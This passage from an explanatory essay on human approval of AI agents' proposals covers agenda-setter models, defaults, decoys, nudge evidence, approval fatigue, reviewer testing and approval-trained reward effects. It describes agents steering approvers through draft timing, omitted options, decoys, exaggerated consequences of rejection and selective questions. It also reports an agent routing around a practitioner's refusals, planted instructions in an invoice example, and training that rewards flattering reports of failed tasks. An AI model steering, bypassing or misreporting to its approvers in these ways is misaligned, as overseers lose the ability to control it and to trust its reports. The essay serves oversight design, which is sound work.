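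Romer and Rosenthal also suggest a test using Oregon's school districts, which could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916. Some districts had such a low base that they faced a fall-back of zero. The model predicts that these districts will spend more than otherwise similar ones with a high base. If competition gave voters what they wanted, the fall-back would make no difference to spending. The two were still preparing the statistical test when they published the model.

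They conclude that voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. The same reasoning applies to approval rules for agents. If a company requires approval for the whole maintenance budget and all maintenance stops when the manager says no, the agent can get up to 100. If the company automatically renews a basic budget of 45 and requires approval only for changes, the agent can get 55. Doing nothing is a good fallback for an email or a file deletion, which can usually wait, but a poor one when a contract is about to expire or a server is under attack.

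In the model, the setter cannot change the status quo, but an agent sometimes can through the timing of its proposals. If a draft arrives a month before the maintenance contract ends, the manager has time to look for alternatives, but if it arrives the day before, rejecting it could leave the building without cover. A slow agent gains this advantage even if nothing in its training favoured delay.

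An agent can also benefit by proposing nothing. Suppose spending is already at 65, and the manager would reject any increase but approve a cut to 50. If no one else drafts budgets, the agent can hold spending at 65 by never proposing the cut, and the approval log will contain no decision to review.

### Amending, asking again and knowing the consequences

The result of 80 depends on the manager being unable to amend the draft. If she can freely write in any figure and the draft doesn't change her view, she chooses 50. The status quo then makes no difference, because she no longer has to choose between it and the draft. Even if the draft does influence her view, she chooses about 62 rather than 80.

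Amending usually takes effort, which gives the agent some of its power back. Suppose amending is as bad for her as a budget that is off by 10. She will then accept any draft up to 60 and amend anything higher, so the agent can get 60. Changing a figure in a budget takes seconds, but a programmer who would need a day to rewrite a code change may in practice only be able to approve or reject it, even if she has the right to amend it.

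Amending the total may also leave the details to the agent. If the manager cuts the budget to 50 and asks for a revised plan, the agent chooses what to drop. It could drop the boiler service, which she cares about most, making the original 80 look more reasonable. She needs to be able to amend the contents as well as the total.

The right to ask for another draft can help either the manager or the agent. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a setter who can exploit a series of votes. Suppose the agent does not know whether the manager wants 40 or 50, and both are equally likely. With a status quo of 20, she would accept up to 60 if she wants 40 and up to 80 if she wants 50. If the agent has only one attempt, a draft of 80 passes half the time and gives an average of 50, so the agent does better by proposing 60, which always passes. If it can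 redraft after a rejection, it can start at 80 and then drop to 60, for an average of 70. This works only if she judges each draft by itself. A manager who wants 50 and expects a lower second draft will refuse the 80 and wait.

The model also assumes that the approver knows what will happen if she says no. If the agent convinces the manager that rejection would cut spending to 10 when spending would really stay at 20, she will accept up to 90. Exaggerating the harm of rejection has the same effect on her decision as causing that harm. The approval screen should therefore take its description of the status quo from the company's records instead of the agent's account.

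### Offers that people refuse

In laboratory tests, people who control the agenda do less well than the model predicts. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) tested whether a person with a monopoly on proposals could impose their favourite among the options that beat the status quo. The monopoly let the proposer bargain with the voters but not impose that option.

One reason may be that people turn down offers they think are unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but Colin Camerer's survey of the experiments in *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) reports that people refuse offers below about 20% of the sum roughly half the time. If the manager similarly insisted on at least a third of the possible improvement of 30, she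 would refuse anything above 70. This would limit the agent, but the budget could still be 20 higher than she wants.

This protection may be weaker against software, because people seem to refuse partly in reaction to the person who made the offer. In *Pivotal decision making agenda power and collective responsibility attribution*, a 2024 experiment on group decisions, people disproportionately punished whoever had proposed an unfair division. In a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, people refused unfair offers from a human more often than the same offers from a computer. Unfairness is also easy to see in the ultimatum game, because both players know the total. But a manager who receives a draft of 80 may not know that a good plan for 50 was possible.

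### Options the agent leaves out

Agents often offer a menu instead of a single draft, but this does not by itself reduce their influence. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling only a group's agenda appears, in some circumstances, to be enough to control its decision. An agent that favours spending could offer the manager budgets of 78, 79 and 80. She would choose 78, which is almost what she would have got from a single draft.

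Omissions can also be accidental. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price that matches the website, and the teacher checks it and approves the purchase. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state and gave the resident price without showing that there was another.

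The researchers tested the effect of such omissions on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each participant considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They gave an estimate, looked at AI-generated analyses of real data and then estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers chose for its extreme result. For the other they saw either three or nine defensible analyses with different results.

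Seeing alternatives reduced the weight of advice for an extreme result by 0.28, a large drop (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). The researchers excluded some extreme values that their original plan would have kept, so the size of the drop is less certain than the interval suggests.

People rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific different variable or statistical model, and ten others mentioned such changes in general terms. Approvers therefore cannot be expected to notice what is missing just because they are free to ask. Showing the alternatives added more than two minutes of reading on average, and people found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses reduced the weight on extreme results by only 0.08 more than showing three did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

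### Preselected options

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does not choose another. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 people. It compared choices where people had to opt out of something with choices where they had to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and negative in two.

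Defaults were more effective when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People can easily see an agent's preselected option as a recommendation, so defaults may work well on approval screens.

The 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults, and the effect compared with no default can be much smaller. In an organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the default of not donating. *The Limits of Defaults* also reports that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects.

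Evidence from hospitals shows how defaults can affect professionals at work. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* covers nine changes to the defaults in hospital ordering systems, all of which reportedly improved outcomes. In one case, staff wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered it for 7% of patients before the default changed, 59.4% afterward, and 7.5% once the researchers reversed the change. The drop after the reversal is strong evidence that the default caused the increase. However, three of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and doctors may not have objected to an inexpensive blood test.

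A default can also be a useful clue. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had people repeatedly choose one of three shapes and paid them according to the chosen shape's area minus its price. In one version, with 306 participants, the software preselected a shape, and the researchers varied how often it was the best choice. When the preselection had been no better than chance, it had no effect on average. People were about 1.6 percentage points more likely to choose the preselected shape for each 10-point increase in the preselection's past success rate.

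If an agent usually preselects good options, approvers may therefore keep following its preselections when it picks a bad one. But the participants saw the value of all three shapes after every choice, so they could learn whether to trust the default. Approvers seldom find out what the other options would have achieved.

### Decoys

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described another way to influence a choice in 1982. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines their "attraction effect" as a reversal of preference between two options after the addition of a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. For example, an agent could offer the manager three maintenance contracts:

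| Contract | Price | Repairs start within |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50,000 | 48 hours |
| Premium | $80,000 | 8 hours |
| Decoy | $85,000 | 12 hours |

The decoy costs more than the premium contract and is slower, so nobody should choose it, though it is faster than the basic contract. Adding it can make the premium contract look like a bargain, even though it should not affect the choice between the other two.

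The decoy effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Forsgren and colleagues cite failures to replicate it and studies in which the decoy made people less likely to choose the neighbouring option. In their own experiment, the effect was slight when the decoy was uninformative and larger when the option with a decoy had tended to be the best one. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect mostly appeared when people saw the options described in numbers, and largely disappeared when they saw pictures or tried the products. Approval screens often describe options in numbers, so decoys might work there, but a manager with a firm budget of 50 has little reason to be swayed by one.

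### The dispute over nudges

Defaults and decoys are types of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose any option. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They argued that studies with disappointing results had often gone unpublished, and adjusting for this reduced the average to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original conclusion.

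For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues lowered the estimated average effect from 0.58 to 0.12. The interval ran from 0 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with no effect or a substantial one. They also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives this variation more weight. It argues that the corrected models imply an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44 among nudges with a positive effect, and that the overall average is near zero only because the models also infer many unpublished negative effects. This is a fair criticism of the claim that nudges do nothing. But an average of only the positive effects must be positive, so the figure does not help a designer predict which nudges will work. Data Colada, a blog about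 research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless.

Broader evidence suggests that typical effects are small. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after, again with a lot of variation.

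Neither 0.43 nor 0.04 is a good estimate of the effect of a preselected button on a particular approval screen. A company can measure that effect by randomly varying which option, if any, its software preselects and comparing what people approve. The effect may depend on how strong the approvers' own views are. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that susceptibility to nudges depends on whether people already wanted the option, but not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. If so, a note saying that the agent preselected an option would do little to protect a manager who has no view of her own.

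### When an AI arranges the choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much an AI can influence people by ranking and recommending products. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

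| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI also tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI persuaded while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

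The detection score is the share of books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted. People who noticed no bias score zero. If people had ignored the promotion, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book.

Position alone had a small effect. When the AI only showed sponsored books first, people chose them more often than chance would predict, but not significantly more often than with the search page. Persuasion had a much larger effect, and the books' quality cannot explain it because the sponsored books were selected at random. The labels and the warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

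People who had been persuaded did not seem to value their book less, since they kept it about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. An approver's satisfaction with her choice is therefore poor evidence that the agent did not steer it.

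These readers could ask for other books from a large catalogue, whereas an approver who sees three drafts has fewer ways to find a fourth. The small effect of position therefore probably understates how much an agent can influence the approver by leaving options out.

Agents are susceptible to how options are arranged, as well as to how they are worded. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that preselecting a product in an online shopping task made AI agents roughly nine times as likely to choose it. All six models tested were susceptible to nudges, and more deliberate reasoning did not remove the bias. As with a supplier's wording, the approver would see only the resulting recommendation.

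### Asking for several options

One remedy is to require the agent to offer several options, which helps more when the options differ more. Suppose each idea has a 40% chance of meeting the manager's needs. If the agent offers three unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If it offers three versions of the same idea, which succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40%.

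Language models tend toward the second result. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds that using AI to generate product ideas reduces their diversity, and looks for ways to restore it, such as combining ideas from different models and having people identify customers' problems before the AI suggests solutions. An approver can do something similar by asking for plans that differ in kind, such as repairing the boiler, replacing it or leasing one. Even then, the agent can put less work into the plans it doesn't favour, so the approver may still not have three serious options.

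The manager gains more control if she sets the criteria before the agent drafts anything. If she asks for complete plans at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, one of them will be within 5 of any figure she prefers in that range. When the agent chooses the figures, the nearest plan can be almost 30 away. The agent still decides what each plan contains, but it can no longer leave out the whole range she wants.

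An agent can influence a decision by choosing which criteria to ask about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks customers about a feature on which a sponsored product does well. Even if a customer answers truthfully and the assistant follows the answer, it can recommend a worse product because it never asked about something the customer cares about more. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows how this could happen but not how often people would be misled. In the budget example, an agent might ask the manager how important it is to avoid breakdowns but not how important it is to save money. She should therefore write down her criteria before reading the agent's questions.

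The approver will still miss some criteria. The teacher who wanted aquarium tickets gave the children's ages in advance because ages often affect prices, but did not think of residency. An approver may recognise an important criterion only after she sees the options. She then needs to be able to add it and get new drafts, while an acceptable fallback stays in place so that she does not have to accept one of the old drafts to meet a deadline.

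## What happens to attention over many approvals

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they handle more approval requests. The manager signs one maintenance budget a year and can spend an afternoon on it, but a programmer who works with a coding agent may answer hundreds of requests a day to run commands, read files or install packages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts in their responses to a US government consultation.

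### How approving becomes a habit

Most requests are harmless, so an approver who clicks "allow" is nearly always right. Refusing immediately gives her more work, because the agent stops and she has to work out what it should do instead. The agent may also get around the refusal. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route stayed within the limits. A bad approval, by contrast, often has no visible effect. If a command copies a password to the wrong place, weeks may pass before anyone notices.

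A simple model shows how quickly these conditions can wear down a careful person. Suppose an approver starts out thinking that 1 request in 20 is harmful, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen 20 requests, one of them harmful. After n more requests with no visible trouble, her estimate is

1 / (20 + n).

Suppose also that a harmful approval takes four hours to repair and that careful reading catches half of the harmful requests. Reading the first request is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 × 240 = 6 minutes of her time. After 50 requests with no sign of harm, reading the next one is worth about 100 seconds. After 480, it is worth 14 seconds, slightly less than the 16 seconds people spent on the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

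Her reasoning is sound only if the harm from bad approvals becomes visible. If 1% of the 480 requests were harmful and only a tenth of those were ever discovered to be harmful, she would have approved about five harmful requests, with a 62% chance of having noticed none of them.

Research on older kinds of prompt found the same habit. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few people paid attention to the permissions a phone app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. Security warnings worked much better with some designs than with others. Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained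 one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

### Anthropic's approval data

The largest body of data on agent approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were harmful, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive, such as one allowing every Python program. About 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,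 and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no approval prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and the files they can reach, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, people had turned on automatic approval rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

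To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

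Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 commands the check had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If human and automatic errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the check also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

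Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

If every tester had stopped commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, so fatigue within the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Rest breaks would not fix the other possible causes. The testers may have already had a habit of approving commands, or may not have understood them. They also had little reason to care, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

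That artificial setting is the main reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to people at work. Someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, though knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful than usual. The result is also much worse than in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where people shown the conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful proposals. But half of the proposals in that experiment were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

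Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and people may keep manual approval because their work is riskier.

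Because of these results, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. These users now have to opt in to the older default, in which Claude Code asked before doing anything dangerous. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

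### What practitioners say and do

Programmers report being more careful than the tester study found. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than they reported.

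Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals has poor evidence of what a user wants it to do from now on. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or facing a deadline. An agent that treated those clicks as her preference would permanently allow an action she may have approved only because she wasn't paying attention.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete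 data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey cannot show why, though heavier exposure to agents probably brings both more reports of problems and more approval requests. Developers who inspect the line-by-line differences between old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, such as destructive commands, without close review.

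Public code repositories record what reviewers did, so studying them avoids the reliance on memory that surveys have. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people across 11,429 reviews. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews ending in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
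| Reviews asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation because people commented less as they approved more. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved with each update. Reviewers may still have learned to give agents clearer tasks. Even at the end of the period, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval.

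### Rules written in advance

If repeated prompts wear people down, an obvious remedy is to have them decide once, in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the assistant proposed to read the person's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

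One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The last group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, including writing rules |
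|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either.

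This happened because most of the rules people wrote still required their approval. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and only 10 were "allow" rules. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so people had personally approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

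Every attempt to read private information in the scripted day was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping any necessary action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category, and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Keeping the decision open was reasonable, since participants could not know in advance which requests would come. But people who had answered "never" to a question about a kind of action before the day began were later asked to approve such an action 56 times, and they approved it 24 times.

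Fatigue cannot explain this result, because the people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Cutting prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that people will look harder at the ones that remain. Yan cannot say why people with rules approved more. Writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already taken precautions, or overreach may have stood out more to people who also had to approve trivial steps such as searching the inbox.

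Some of the approvals may also have been sincere. Even in the group whose approval was required for every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar among those assigned at random. Participants in all three groups reported feeling strongly in control, which is further evidence that approvers' own ratings do not show how much control they have.

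### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Users reject a plan 13 times as often as they reject a permission prompt. This may mean people still review carefully when the question is worth their attention. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, it arrives before there is any work to lose, and rejecting it often just means asking for a better one. A permission prompt interrupts a job the person wants finished to show a command whose effects may be hard to work out.

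Interviews support this reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents and breaking tasks into small pieces, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. More of Wu and colleagues' respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (about 65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

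The gap does not prove that people review plans well, though, because a plan can fail to match what someone wants in many more ways than a routine command can be dangerous. A reviewer who was equally careful with both would still reject more plans. Comparing the quality of review would require planting known errors in plans as well as in prompts.

Time is a good practical reason to move approval toward plans and a few consequential actions. Hossain and colleagues' most effective screen took people about 33 seconds. At that pace, 200 prompts a day would take almost two hours, while 10 would take less than six minutes.

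But a plan covers only what the agent intends at the start. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent then does, and judge the result partly by how good the plan looked. In the invoice example, a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals would have been acceptable. The problem arose later, when the agent read the planted instructions in the vendor's note. A person who had approved the plan would have even less reason to suspect the email at the end. Approving plans can therefore replace many routine prompts, but not the check on an action that sends something outside the company.

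### Loss of reviewing skill

A person who no longer knows how to do the work cannot review it properly, even if a night's sleep restores their attention. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more an automated system can do, the less its human operators practice, so they are least prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires, and that current products make this worse. They want developers and employers to take the mental demands on overseers as seriously as the agent's abilities.

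The evidence they cite supports parts of this position, and the strongest comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres or in their patients could have contributed.

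Another study they cite measured electrical activity in the brain and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may only reflect an easier task, and writing an essay is different from reviewing someone else's work. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, which Passi co-wrote, developers described a shallow understanding of code they had not written, and one struggled to change a font size. Being unfamiliar with a particular program makes it harder to review, but it doesn't show that a developer's ability to program is declining.

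None of these studies measured how well people reviewed an agent's proposals before and after months of approving them. The claim that oversight itself makes people worse at overseeing is therefore a plausible extrapolation. The colonoscopy results suggest that people get worse because they stop doing the task unaided. If so, an approver who still does some of the work herself might get only slightly worse.

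Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They accept that better tools would help, but say no interface can make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, and reviewers who do not benefit from the approval. A company has to know whether its reviewers are losing attention or skill, because breaks and rotation address attention but only practice can preserve skill.

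### Telling real approval from empty approval

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as more autonomous when people approve its proposals reflexively, and they list several signs of this to look for in the approval log. The simplest is review time, since someone who approves a 40-line command in one second has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, and whether review time fails to rise when the proposals become more complex.

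Long review times are harder to interpret than short ones. In Yu and colleagues' data, as reviewers gained experience, the median delay between a code change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and they left fewer comments. The changes were probably waiting in a queue. Software can record how long a proposal is open on the screen, but not whether the reviewer is thinking about it.

The share of proposals that people edit or reject is also useful, but a low share, like a high approval rate, could mean either that the reviewer is inattentive or that the agent is good.

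Planted test proposals can measure reviewers' attention because the company knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a materially wrong proposal and intercepting it so that approving it does no harm. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Anthropic's tester study used this method with one planted command per person, which is enough to measure a group but gives little information about an individual.

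A company can learn quite a lot about a reviewer from ten tests. Someone who catches 90% of errors would catch at least eight out of ten planted ones 93% of the time, while someone who catches half would do so less than 6% of the time. If the company plants one test in every 100 requests, a reviewer who handles 100 requests a day completes ten tests in two working weeks.

Planting bad proposals as tests may also improve the review that the tests measure. If 1 ordinary request in 1,000 is harmful, adding 1 test per 100 requests raises the number of bad proposals the reviewer sees from 1 to about 11 per 1,000. Careful reading then catches a bad proposal more often, and she can find out right away when she misses a test.

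The tests have to resemble the errors that matter, however. A reviewer may learn to spot an obviously destructive command and still miss an ordinary-looking email with the wrong attachment. A reviewer who fears missing a test might refuse too much, so the company should also track how many legitimate proposals she approves. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that any measure tends to lose its value once people try to improve it. They suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining.

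A company could test whether an agent is steering managers' budgets by randomly varying the drafts. Planted errors can't test this, because no figure between $50,000 and $80,000 is an error. Across many budgets of this kind, the software would randomly show each manager either the agent's figure or one $10,000 lower, with both figures acceptable. If the signed budgets differ by $10,000 on average, the managers are signing whatever they see, and if they don't differ, the managers are setting the figure themselves. If managers give the agent's figure the usual weight of advice, about 39%, the difference would be about $3,900.

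## What an agent learns when it is trained on approval

The agent in the budget example leans toward spending because its training rewarded it for preventing breakdowns without counting the cost. Training on approval can also bias an agent, even when the objective looks harmless. If an agent is rewarded whenever a reviewer accepts its work, training strengthens whatever led the reviewer to accept it. Reviewers respond partly to the quality of the work and partly to how good it looks, so an agent can come to steer its approvers without planning to.

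### The arithmetic of selection

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a reviewer's score for a draft is S = Q + A. Q is the draft's true quality, and A is its appearance, meaning everything else that raises the score, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Q and A are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The expected quality of a draft with score S is then

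S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(A)).

If quality and appearance have the same variance, the fraction is 1/2, so only half of any gain in score is a real improvement. If appearance has three times the variance of quality, the fraction falls to 1/4.

Suppose training amounts to keeping the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who saw quality directly would pick a draft about 2.5 above average. Selecting by score yields a draft 1.8 above average in quality if appearance and quality have equal variance, and 1.3 above if appearance has three times the variance. In the second case the score itself rises by 5.0, so a company that tracked only scores would think the agent had improved four times as much as it had.

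Quality still rises in both cases, so training on approval is better than no selection. But selection can lower quality if work that looks good tends to be bad. Selecting by score raises quality only if Var(Q) + Cov(Q, A) is positive, where Q is quality and A is appearance. If quality has a variance of 1, appearance has twice the standard deviation of quality, and their correlation is −0.6, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and choosing higher-scoring drafts makes the work worse. An agent faces such a conflict when it has failed at a task and an honest report would earn a bad rating.

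### Reviewers who approved more wrong answers

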